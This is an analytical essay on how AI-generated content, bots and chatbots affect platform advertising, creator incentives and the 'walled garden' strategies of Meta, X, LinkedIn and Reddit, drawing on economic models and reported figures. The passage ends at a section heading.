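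The $16 billion also overstates what Meta would lose by removing these ads, because the auction would give their space to the next bidder. If a scammer wins at $12 per thousand impressions and an honest shop would have paid $10, removing the scammer costs Meta $2. Honest advertisers also pay more when scammers bid against them.

Reuters' later report on China shows more clearly what enforcement could do. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad. In the second half of that year, a special team at Meta cut the share of that revenue coming from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta disbanded the team after Zuckerberg became involved, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

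Meta set targets to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Courts may push it to move faster. Rhode Island sued in October over Meta's alleged profits from scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Users have also sued, and Meta is asking a court to dismiss their case. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's argument that its terms of service "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

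Meta probably has a stronger incentive to remove bots than scams. Scam ads hurt users, who pay Meta nothing, whereas bots that load ads cheat the advertisers who pay for those ads. Reuters found that in 2022 Meta had its staff focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scammers risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. If Meta treats bots the same way, it will most quickly remove the ones that advertisers can detect.

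### Assistants that replace visits, and advertisements inside them

AI could also cut advertising income without any bot pretending to be a person. Someone planning a holiday might once have read ten web pages with three ads on each. At $10 per thousand impressions, those 30 ads earned the sites 30 cents. If the person asks a chatbot instead, it may fetch 20 pages, and the sites will record 20 automated visits and no human impressions. The bot share of their traffic rises, but they lose money because the person no longer visits.

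Shoppers seem to be moving some of their product research to ChatGPT. Its share of consumer product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*, which cites the publication's own research arm. It is unclear whether this is the share of people who used ChatGPT at all or the share of their searches. Sites that people visit to find an answer should lose the most. Instagram and TikTok are less exposed because people rarely open them to look something up, while Reddit, which answers many such questions, is more exposed. Meta's figures for 2026 show no sign of such a loss.

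Some advertising money is moving to AI chatbots along with readers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adult users in the United States on February 9, 2026, and in May it opened a self-service system that lets advertisers bid per click. The ads appear on the free and cheaper paid versions. *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and does not give advertisers access to private chats.

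On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that its advertising business had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. A run rate scales recent income up to a full year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

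Income for 2026 will be much smaller than the annual rate. If that rate rose steadily from zero to $1 billion by the end of August and to $2 billion by the end of November, then stayed at $3 billion through December, the year's total would be about $0.9 billion. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads this year, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Its target for the end of the decade is $100 billion a year, investingLive (2026) reported, citing Semafor, which would require ad revenue to more than double every year. The $3 billion rate is a little over 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, which was running at about $252 billion a year in the third quarter.

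ChatGPT ads are selling, but it is less certain that they work. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. Some of the early spending may be experimental, and advertisers could withdraw it if the ads don't lead to sales.

Chatbot owners also have to persuade advertisers to trust their figures. In February 2026, when ChatGPT was just starting to show ads, DoubleVerify commissioned a survey of 2,020 marketing and advertising decision-makers. In North America, 63% were somewhat to very concerned about advertising inside AI platforms, compared with 50% worldwide. When asked what would make them more comfortable, the North Americans most often chose clear reports of where their ads appear and reliable measurement of results (39% each).

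## Why platforms pay for AI content and also remove it

Advertisers pay Meta because people watch, so a platform's interest in AI content depends on how it affects viewing time. It may increase viewing time at first and reduce it later. One more post costs almost nothing to store and show, and if it is amusing, people stay a little longer and see more ads. But if poor posts fill the feed, some readers leave, and the people who write or film things get less attention and post less.

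Suppose a platform has 100 million hours of viewing a month. A flood of AI posts raises each user's viewing by 2% at once but drives away an extra 0.2% of the audience every month. Viewing in month n, in millions of hours, is then:

viewing = 100 × 1.02 × 0.998ⁿ

After three months, viewing is 101.4 million hours, so managers who ran a three-month test would count the AI posts a success. Viewing falls below 100 million hours in month 10. By month 19, the later losses have cancelled the early gains, and so much else has changed that nobody could easily trace the decline to its cause.

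Some of the harm also falls on rival platforms. Suppose a filmmaker posts the same videos on four platforms, and each platform earns $25 from them. One platform crowds the filmmaker out with AI videos that bring in $40, and the filmmaker stops making videos. That platform gains $15, while the other three lose $75 between them. If the filmmaker or the audience instead moves to another platform, the first platform bears the whole loss and its rivals gain. Platforms therefore have the most reason to remove such AI content when creators and audiences have a better platform to move to.

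### The market for lemons, and where the comparison fails

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can destroy a market, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Suppose owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, but they can't tell good cars from bad. At a price of $8,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $8,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $4,000 to their owners, and so $6,000 to buyers. If buyers offer $6,000, owners who value their cars at more than that won't sell, and the remaining cars are worth an average of $4,500 to buyers. The price keeps falling until nobody trades, although a sale of any of the cars could have left both sides better off.

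A feed could unravel in a similar way. Readers who can't tell a thoughtful post from machine-made filler skim everything. A post that took an hour to write gets the same two seconds as filler, so its author stops writing. The average post then gets worse, and readers skim even faster.

The lemons argument fits posts less well than used cars, because a reader can scroll past a bad post after a few seconds, whereas a car buyer pays the full price before learning what the car is like. The ranking system also tracks who kept reading and shows the better post to more people, so its author can earn more than the average reward. The argument is stronger for qualities that readers can't judge even after reading to the end. An invented story about recovering from an operation may hold people's attention as well as a true one, and the ranking system will promote both.

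Human creators can also lose to AI when quality isn't hidden from buyers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online marketplace for images. After AI-made images entered, the total number of images for sale soared and the number of human-made ones fell dramatically, as a lemons model would predict, but buyers preferred the AI images.

### Two models of human and AI creators

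*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that can't detect AI content. Each creator either makes something by hand, at a cost, that suits people with the same tastes, or uses AI for free and gets a random draw from what the AI tends to produce. The platform and the creators share the revenue from reactions. Extra posts for the same audience bring diminishing returns.

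In the simplest version, half the audience prefers one style of post and half prefers another. The platform's revenue is proportional to the sum, over the two groups, of √(share of viewers × share of posts). If posts split evenly, the sum is √0.25 + √0.25 = 1. If everyone uses an AI that makes 90% of its posts in one style, the sum is √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), or 0.89. The platform loses 11% of its revenue because half its audience has too few posts in the style it prefers.

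Each post for the neglected half would then earn three times as much as a post for the other half. Chaimanowong proposes using this difference by having the platform pay a fixed bonus for any post whose revenue passes a threshold. The bonus would go mostly to people who make posts by hand for neglected tastes. In a ten-round simulation, with a new AI model trained each round on the previous round's posts, the best bonus tested raised total profit by about 8%.

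The result depends on how good the AI is. If the platform keeps 85% of revenue, a bonus raises profit when 10% or 15% of the AI's output suits the neglected half. At 20%, the platform earns the most by paying no bonus and letting every creator use AI. Real creators can increasingly steer AI toward a neglected taste without the extra effort that Chaimanowong's model requires. A real bonus would also go to any popular post, including one that AI made.

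*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models posting as a contest in which each creator's share of attention depends on how much good content they make compared with everyone else. AI is free to use, but its quality depends on how much content humans have made for it to learn from. When all creators compete on one topic, there is a stable outcome where the least efficient creators switch to AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. As AI improves, the few who still work by hand may earn more on average than the AI users, because so many others have switched. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome, because when one creator switches to AI, another may make less for it to learn from, which makes the AI worse and leads the first creator to switch back.

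Evidence from Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, fits these predictions only partly. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists in the months around the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. Comic artists were less exposed to AI because a comic needs characters who look the same from panel to panel. In November, 22% of new illustrations were AI-made, compared with 4% of comics. Relative to the comic artists, illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%. Those who linked to commercial sites, such as paid subscription pages, cut theirs by 14.3%.

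Fewer than 0.5% of established creators on Pixiv took up AI, so the influx of AI images came mainly from newcomers, not from the high-cost incumbents whom Yao and colleagues expected to switch. The top 1% of illustrators by output cut back disproportionately, although one might expect them to survive. Pixiv asks uploaders to declare AI images and checks with its own detector, so hidden authorship probably wasn't the main problem. Illustrators lost attention, measured in bookmarks per post, and pulled back most from franchises that drew many AI images. Kim and colleagues point out that Pixiv could still gain if AI users enlarge the market, even at the illustrators' expense.

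Creators also respond to a platform's apparent stance on AI. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Popular creators and those who also posted elsewhere, whom platforms have the most reason to keep happy, cut back more on Lofter than others did.

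### What platforms pay for

Most payment programs reward views or reactions, regardless of how the post was made. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes one or two AI videos a day about a kitten and its muscular father, spending an hour or two on each. YouTube's advertising program paid him $9,000 in May 2025, more than he expected to earn in a year at an entry-level job after graduating, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*.

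Other producers work on a larger scale. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who make such videos, many of them in China, India and Vietnam. A man they call Xiaonan, who started making them after an internet company laid him off, ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and said he earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. He and two partners also sell classes to students, housewives and unemployed people. Another method is to take a video already popular on Douyin, TikTok's sister app in mainland China, add AI narration in French or Indonesian, and post it abroad. Some producers run dozens of accounts, each aimed at a different country.

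PPC Land reported in 2025 that TikTok's Creator Fund paid between 2 and 4 cents per thousand views. At those rates, earning $5,500 in a month would take 140 to 275 million views, so Xiaonan was probably paid under a program with higher rates. A million views would bring $20 to $40 from the Creator Fund. That can't support a film crew, but it is worth having for a clip that took minutes to generate, especially where wages are low. Meta has paid bonuses for AI-made posts in India and the Philippines, and X shares revenue with verified users whose posts draw reactions from other verified users.

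These interviews show how the business works but not how many people make a living from it, because the people who agree to talk, or who sell courses, are likely to be the successful ones.

### Impression zombies

X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023, and Japanese users were soon calling the accounts that filled the replies to popular posts to collect views "impression zombies." *Impression Zombies* (Uehara and Murayama, 2026) is the first quantitative study of them. It covers 9,909 replies, collected in one week of July 2024, to 101 Japanese posts that had each passed 50,000 likes within a day. Four people judged each reply, and 44% of the replies were classified as zombie replies because at least two judges found them irrelevant to the post or mechanical in their language.

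The researchers also classified 5,497 of the accounts and labeled 993 of them, or 18%, as zombies. Zombies posted an average of 43 times a day, compared with 14 for the other accounts. Among accounts less than 500 days old, roughly those created since the payments began, zombies averaged 87 posts a day and the others 14. Zombies' profiles often contained the phrase "follow back", probably because a larger following helps an account qualify for payment.

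Some of the findings follow partly from how accounts were labeled. An account was more likely to count as a zombie if it had a foreign-looking name, a profile in another language or the verification mark that X requires for payment. This helps explain why the zombies' profiles contained English phrases, and a genuine fan writing from abroad could have met several of the criteria. The zombies' posting rates are better evidence because the labels didn't depend on them.

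Zombie accounts' posting peaked at 3 p.m., three hours after other users' peak, and varied by day of the week. Uehara and Murayama take this as a sign that people were involved, so many zombies may not be bots in the strict sense. Zombies do the most damage when readers most need information, as when they spread fake rescue requests after the earthquake in Ishikawa on January 1, 2024.

The two researchers trained a classifier on the mismatch between a post and its reply, and it was right about 92% of the time. It might do worse today, because a language model can read the post and write a relevant reply, as the 42,000 chatbot accounts that X removed in July 2026 presumably did. Platforms would also have less need for classifiers if replies earned no money. By 2025, X was counting only reactions from verified accounts toward payouts, so zombie accounts earn nothing from unverified readers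 but still have a reason to react to one another.

### The platforms' own AI tools

Platforms also build tools for making AI content. YouTube offers its creators AI backgrounds, and its parent company, Google, makes the video generator Veo. LinkedIn had a button that rewrote members' posts. Meta built Vibes and OpenAI built Sora, both feeds of AI video. Meta also wants to generate advertisements. Mark Zuckerberg has described "infinite creative", a system that would produce endless variations of an ad and replace much of what ad agencies do.

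Advertising tools are the easiest of these to justify, because a better ad can earn Meta more money without adding to the number of posts. Writing tools are harder to justify. They help shy or busy people post, but they also make posts less worth reading on a service like LinkedIn, where readers partly want to know how someone thinks. Jason Koebler, a cofounder of 404 Media, told the US radio network NPR, in the story Michigan Public republished, that platforms aren't really taking a hard line, partly because they are all invested in AI. Koebler thinks they expect most online content to be AI-made in five years and expect people to want to see it.

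### Measures that cut the reward

LinkedIn has changed its policy the most. In May 2026 it said it would leave up posts it believed to be slop but often keep them from spreading beyond the poster's direct contacts, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. At the end of July it replaced its rewriting tool, "Enhance your post", with one that only proofreads. It also added a "seems like AI slop" button and new classifiers that keep suspected slop out of recommendations. Tubefilter (2026) reported that LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that "AI and slop are not the same thing" and that members should hear from people, not just from a detector that might be wrong.

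More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and views of what LinkedIn classed as slop fell 40% in a few weeks, according to Rogelberg. If LinkedIn had cut the views of every AI-written post by 40%, and those posts had previously drawn as many views each as others, their share of views would have fallen from 42% to about 30%. The real effect must be smaller, because LinkedIn is targeting only slop. The 40% also leaves out any slop that its classifiers miss, so the drop will look larger as producers learn to evade them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that the company had also blocked billions of automated comment attempts in a few months. Like Facebook's removals, that total gives little indication of how many got through.

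Limiting reach changes incentives because people on LinkedIn want reach. Dropping the rewriting tool probably matters less, since anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot. Dropping it may still reassure members who write their own posts, if they respond to signals as the artists on Lofter did.

Other platforms withhold money. YouTube already refused to pay for "repetitive" videos, and in 2025 it widened the rule to cover "inauthentic" ones, which it described as mass-produced or repetitive. The rule doesn't mention AI, and it's unclear whether two kitten videos a day with the same characters would break it. Social Media Today reports that YouTube has since limited earnings from AI copies of other creators' work, X has limited earnings from AI deepfakes, and Snapchat will no longer recommend wholly AI-made videos in Spotlight, its public video feed.

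Losing payment should drive out people like Xiaonan, who work for the money and can see what each account earns. It won't deter people who post to find clients, sell a course or, like Digg's spammers, rank higher on Google. Limiting reach works against more of these people. Both measures depend on correct detection, and a mistake can cost an honest creator their income.

Spotify said in July 2026 that it had taken down 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, according to Rogelberg, though some of these may not have been AI-made. Spotify has a direct reason to remove spam, because streaming services generally pay royalties from a shared pot, so every play of a spam track takes money from other musicians. Large rights holders can also put pressure on platforms by withdrawing their music, a power that an individual illustrator leaving Pixiv lacks. Universal Music Group pulled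 its songs from TikTok in early 2024 and complained, among other things, that AI recordings were diluting the pool that pays human musicians, according to Yao and colleagues.

### Measures that inform

In July 2026 Substack, a newsletter service, partnered with Pangram to let readers scan a post or comment and see an estimate of how much AI helped to write it. The scan doesn't change what Substack recommends or whether writers get paid. It can still reduce writers' income, because they earn money from subscriptions and a reader who learns that a machine wrote a newsletter may cancel. An author on a free feed would lose much less income if readers learned the same thing.

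Pinterest lets users ask for less AI content in their feeds. This cuts a producer's reach only among the people who change the setting, and they may never have clicked on such images anyway.

Labels can come from the poster, a detector or a record in the file. Li and Banks note that TikTok has expanded its automatic labeling and works with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for such records. Under the standard, a camera or AI generator attaches a signed statement of how it made the file, and editing software can add entries. A platform can check the signature at upload and apply a label without guessing. But editing the file or taking a screenshot can remove the record, so a missing record doesn't prove that a file was made without AI. Honest producers get labeled, but those who want to avoid the label usually can.

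*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the choice a creator faces when a platform requires labels on AI content. The figures here are invented to illustrate the model. A handmade post earns $100. The creator keeps $70 of that and spends $50 making the post, for a profit of $20. An AI post of equal quality costs $25 to make, but viewers value it only 60% as much if it is labeled. The platform catches 60% of unlabeled AI posts, and those it catches earn $48 because viewers trust them even less than labeled ones.

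| The creator's choice | Expected revenue | Creator's share | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it by hand | $100 | $70 | $50 | $20 |
| Use AI and label it | $60 | $42 | $25 | $17 |
| Use AI and hide it | $68.80 | $48.16 | $25 | $23.16 |
| Use AI and hide it, with a $10 penalty if caught | $62.80 | $43.96 | $25 | $18.96 |

The labeling rule alone leads this creator to hide the use of AI. Adding a fairly small penalty makes handmade work the creator's best choice. In the full model, compulsory labels raise the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate, and they always lower creators' total profit. When AI is very good, the platform earns the most by setting the penalty at zero. A platform that maximizes profit could therefore relax enforcement as AI-made posts improve.

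### What EU law now requires

Lawmakers can make labeling compulsory even when it doesn't pay. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties took effect on August 2, 2026, includes four that bear on social platforms:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
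- Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. A deepfake here is an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

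Lawmakers agreed in May to give generators already on the market until December 2 to meet the marking duty. That date has passed, so all four duties should now apply.

Much of what people call slop doesn't need a visible label under Article 50, because a cartoon kitten doesn't pass for a real event and a LinkedIn post about leadership is rarely news on a matter of public interest. People who post for purely personal reasons are also exempt. The article applies to those who provide or use AI systems, so a platform that only hosts a video doesn't have to label it, but one that offers its own generator must mark the output.

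The marking duty could matter most to platforms, even though users never see the mark. The mark would give platforms more reliable evidence at upload than a detector does, and they could use it to decide whom to recommend and pay. Producers could still remove the mark or use a generator whose maker ignores the law.

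## Why platforms close themselves off, and what bots change

A platform can demote AI-made posts, or refuse to pay for them, only because its owner decides who gets in and what they see. Under Step 4 of the claim, this control will stop being profitable once machines fill the platform. Owners of these "walled gardens" use at least five kinds of wall: a login requirement, control of the contact list, limits on outside software, exclusive advertising data, and bans on scraping (copying pages in bulk with a program). Bots could make some of these walls more valuable and others less.

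### What each wall earns and costs

A service has network effects when each user gets more out of it as more people join. Switching costs are whatever a user gives up by moving to a rival. Suppose someone has 200 contacts on a platform, 20 of whom also use a new rival, and values being able to reach each one at 10 cents a month. Moving would mean losing 180 contacts, worth $18 a month. The rival has to be $18 a month better in other ways before moving makes sense, so the old platform can get worse by almost that much, by showing more ads or neglecting its app, without losing this user. All 200 contacts might be happier on the rival, but no one person can make the others move.

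Platforms keep that $18 in place by controlling users' contact lists. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, a short-video app. Facebook cut off Vine's access to Facebook users' friend lists the same day, so people who tried Vine had to find their friends there some other way. Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision with "Yup, go for it", according to internal emails that the UK Parliament published in 2018.

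Requiring people to log in lets a platform track what each person reads over months and aim ads at those interests. It also strengthens the platform's legal position against scrapers. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. But users give up some privacy, and people without an account lose access to answers that others wrote for anyone to read.

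A programming interface, or API, lets outside software read and write on a platform without going through its pages. Developers use it for moderation tools, research, and apps that show the platform's posts without its ads. In 2023, Reddit's charges for heavy API use led Apollo, a popular Reddit reader, to shut down. The platform collects fees and draws readers back to its own app, while users lose tools they preferred.

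Advertising data is valuable because nobody else has it. A shop that wants to reach people who spend their evenings in Reddit's running forums has to buy from Reddit, and relies largely on Reddit's own reports of how well the ads did. Users can't take their advertising profiles to a rival that might serve them better. However, McKay (2026) notes in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* that Reddit shares targeting data with paid partners unless users opt out.

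Scraping bans let a platform sell text that scrapers would otherwise take for free. An AI company might value a year of a forum's posts at $60 million. If scraping them costs $5 million and carries a 10% risk of a $100 million court judgment, the expected cost is $15 million, and the company has no reason to pay more than that for a license. If blocks and lawsuits raise the expected cost to $50 million, the forum can charge up to $50 million for the same posts. These measures also affect others who copy pages, including archives and researchers. In August 2025, Reddit said that AI companies had been scraping its posts from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and that it would let the archive save little more than its homepage (Willison, 2025, *11th August 2025*).

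### How bots could lower the walls

Bots can reduce switching costs. If 60 of the 180 contacts in the example turn out to be bots, moving costs the user $12 a month instead of $18, and a weaker rival can win the user over. This matters most on services such as X, where people follow strangers, and less on Facebook, where many contacts are people the user has met. Contact lists were already losing importance before chatbots arrived, as strangers' videos replaced friends' posts.

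A closed platform also has trouble proving that its audience is human, as the fight over Twitter's 5% estimate showed. Without access to the data, researchers can't provide independent evidence that might reassure advertisers who overestimate the number of bots.

A login wall may even increase the number of bot accounts on a platform, because scrapers that could once read anonymously now need accounts. If the platform lets each account open 200 threads a day, copying a million threads a day takes 5,000 accounts.

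### How bots could raise them

The opposite argument is that platforms need to restrict access to tell people from machines. A scraper can spread its requests over thousands of home internet connections, so each looks like one person reading a few pages. An account has an age, a posting history, devices and regular hours, which are harder to fake in bulk. Reddit gave this reason for requiring a login on Old Reddit, the plain version of the site it kept after a 2018 redesign. An employee wrote that logged-in visits provide "a lot more signal", according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit*.

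Human writing may also become more valuable as machine writing spreads. According to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026), Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, described the site's 27 billion posts and comments as a vast, fresh collection of human experiences and preferences. AI companies have paid to license this content, and Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit had signed licensing deals worth a total of $203 million over several years. The deal with Google was reportedly worth $60 million a year, and one with OpenAI followed.

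But the price depends on people writing the posts. A buyer who suspects that chatbots wrote half of them would pay less, or pay someone to sort them. Reddit is in a fairly good position, since GPTZero flagged only about 5% of its posts as AI-generated. To stay there, Reddit has to stop bots from posting as well as scraping, and a login wall helps mainly against scraping.

### Reddit's move behind a login

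On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a "primarily logged-in experience". It will test the change outside the United States before the end of the year and then decide how far to take it. Logged-out visitors will still see the homepage, and people who arrive through a search engine or a shared link will still see the post they came for. Members won't have to give their real names. The app will also have an incognito mode for reading but not for commenting.

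Reddit had been closing off other ways to access its content for three years. Most of the dates below come from official posts quoted by the bloggers Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, and Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*. The July 2024 entry comes from a headline listed in Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Reddit”*.

| Date | Reddit's measure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Charges for heavy use of its API |
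| July 2024 | Blocks search engines' crawlers, except Google's |
| August 2025 | Blocks the Internet Archive from most pages |
| July 2026 | Requires a login for Old Reddit |
| November 13, 2026 | Ends RSS feeds, lists of new posts that other software can read |
| Late 2026 | Tests a logged-in site outside the United States |
| January 12, 2027 | Starts cutting off apps that haven't registered |
| March 2027 | Ends the remaining public access to its API |

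Reddit also plans to limit Old Reddit to members who have used it in the past six months. In 2025 it had promised to keep that version for as long as people used it (Lovejoy, 2026, *Old Reddit a threat to AI data scraping, says platform*).

The people most affected by the API and RSS changes include the volunteer moderators who run Reddit's communities (subreddits) and rely on outside tools. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Reddit wants them rebuilt on its own Developer Platform and has set aside $1 million to help, The Next Web (2026) reported. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted by Tsai, uses RSS to follow Reddit and said he would leave and close the subreddit where he supports his product. He doubted that scraping was the real reason, because Reddit already limited how often software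 could fetch the feeds and could have tightened that limit.

Few people are likely to follow Johnson, judging by what happened in 2023. Moderators shut thousands of subreddits to protest Reddit's API charges. Reddit threatened to replace the moderators, barely changed its prices and got the largest communities back online. A moderator who leaves can't take the members, the archive or the subreddit's name. Reddit has only a minimal friend list, so its switching costs come mostly from these communities, and a few thousand bots do little to reduce those costs.

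### Reddit's results before the wall

Reddit's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, up 53% from a year earlier. Advertising brought in $847 million of that, up 54%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Daily users grew only 12%, to 130.3 million, so ad revenue per daily user rose 37%, from about $4.73 to $6.50. Reddit credited higher prices and more ads shown, without saying how much each contributed. If advertisers were paying less because of bots, the effect was too small to stop prices from rising. Growth in ad revenue has slowed, however, from 74% in the first quarter to 64% in the second and 54% in the third.

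Reddit's audience figures were worse. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reported that daily users in the United States fell 2% from a year earlier to 50.7 million. Weekly users also fell there but rose slightly worldwide, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (2026). The US declines matter because the country supplies about 80% of revenue. Visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October. If that continues, Reddit expects its daily users to fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter. The shares dropped 29% the next day, their worst fall since Reddit went public in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026), though slower sales growth and a weak forecast also worried investors.

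Reddit earned this money before it tested the login wall, so these results can't show whether the wall works, but they do show what Reddit is risking. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, said that over 80% of the money Reddit makes from its audience comes from its app and from logged-in users. Logged-out visitors on the web therefore bring in less than 20%, or at most about $170 million of the quarter's advertising revenue.

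Wong said that logged-in users engage about five times as much as logged-out ones. If creating an account also makes a visitor five times as valuable, the login wall breaks even once one in five visitors signs up, even if the rest never return. But existing members probably signed up because they liked Reddit, and someone who creates an account to read a single answer may use the site much less. If new members were only twice as valuable as logged-out visitors, half of visitors would have to sign up for the wall to break even. Huffman said the company would track the share of visitors who sign up.

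### Advertising, search and scraping as causes

Huffman gave three reasons for the login plan: a better experience through personalization, better advertising, and protection from scraping. He argued that Reddit is now too big to be useful without some personalization, and that "a non-targeted ad is just a waste of space for everybody." Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, wrote that "two of those three reasons seem believable", but did not say which two.

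Only scraping involves bots, and those bots read Reddit without posting on it. Bots that post have always needed an account, so requiring readers to log in does nothing to stop them. Someone who wanted to run AI personas on r/changemyview, as the Zurich researchers did, would face the same obstacles as before.

Reddit's finances also suggest that advertising is the main reason for a login wall. Its non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, was $48 million in the quarter. Even if the wall doubled that, the gain would be less than a third of the $170 million at risk from turning away logged-out visitors. Protecting licenses could decide the matter if the advertising case were close, but Reddit seems unlikely to take the risk for that reason alone. Most large platforms required a login long before AI companies wanted their text.

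Lost search traffic best explains the timing. Wong said Reddit's open pages brought in a lot of visitors from search for ten years. In October 2024, when Reddit's daily audience was growing 47% a year, Huffman boasted that "Reddit" was the sixth most searched word on Google in the United States. Requiring a login to view its web pages would then have turned away a growing number of visitors, so Reddit closed off the access that software used and left the pages open. As Google sends fewer people, a login requirement would turn away fewer visitors.

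According to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026), Huffman's leading explanation for the decline is Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions on the search page itself. He also thought Google might be ranking machine-translated pages lower, mainly outside the United States. Reddit hasn't measured the effect of either. The decline also affected some logged-in and app users, although both groups grew overall during the quarter.

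Bots therefore explain little of the login plan but most of the API and RSS closures. Reddit named scraping as the reason for those closures, which bring few obvious advertising gains beyond moving some readers to its own app. AI as a whole explains much more, because systems that read Reddit's posts and answer searchers directly may have taken away the visitors who made openness worthwhile. This differs from the four-step claim, in which machines drive people away by filling the platform with posts. GPTZero's 5% figure gives little sign of that happening on Reddit.

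### X's limits on automated replies

In February 2026, X's Nikita Bier announced stronger detection of automation and warned that X might suspend accounts without a human tapping on the screen. He told developers to hold off on connecting bots unless they used X's official programming interface (API). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that later that month X tightened the API's rules on automated replies to reduce junk under popular posts.

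The two measures depend on each other. If X only restricted the API, spammers would switch to software that operates the ordinary app or website, which X can't as easily tell apart from a person. If it only hunted for disguised bots, spammers could keep sending replies through the API. Together the measures push automation into a channel where X knows who is responsible, can charge for access and can set the rules. The purge of 42,000 chatbot accounts in July shows that many bots still got through.

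In March 2026, ordinary users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had only liked posts or scrolled. Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them. An owner who controls access to a platform can wrongly lock out many people at once, and each of them loses all their contacts there.

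### Blocking crawlers or sending them a bill

A site's oldest defense against crawlers is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages they may visit. Some crawlers follow it, but nothing forces them to. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a way for sites to charge them. When a crawler requests a page, the site can reply with a "payment required" code and a price. If the crawler's owner agrees to pay, the crawler requests the page again, and Cloudflare delivers it, collects the money and passes it on to the site.

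This can work only with crawlers that identify themselves. A company that hides its crawler behind thousands of home internet connections gets the ordinary page without being charged. Small sites also have little bargaining power, because an AI company can do without any one of them. A platform as large as Reddit can negotiate directly. Reddit is closing free routes to its data but keeping its existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

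Reddit has also sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three others over what it called "industrial-scale" scraping, according to an AP report listed by PBS News Hour. Reddit's complaint said the defendants took its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. To show this, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

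The login plan leaves this gap open. Reddit wants people to reach its posts from Google, so Google must be able to read them. Anyone who can copy Google's results can then get some of the text. Reddit could close the gap by blocking Google, but it would lose its remaining search visitors and might lose the license fee.

### Which walls are rising

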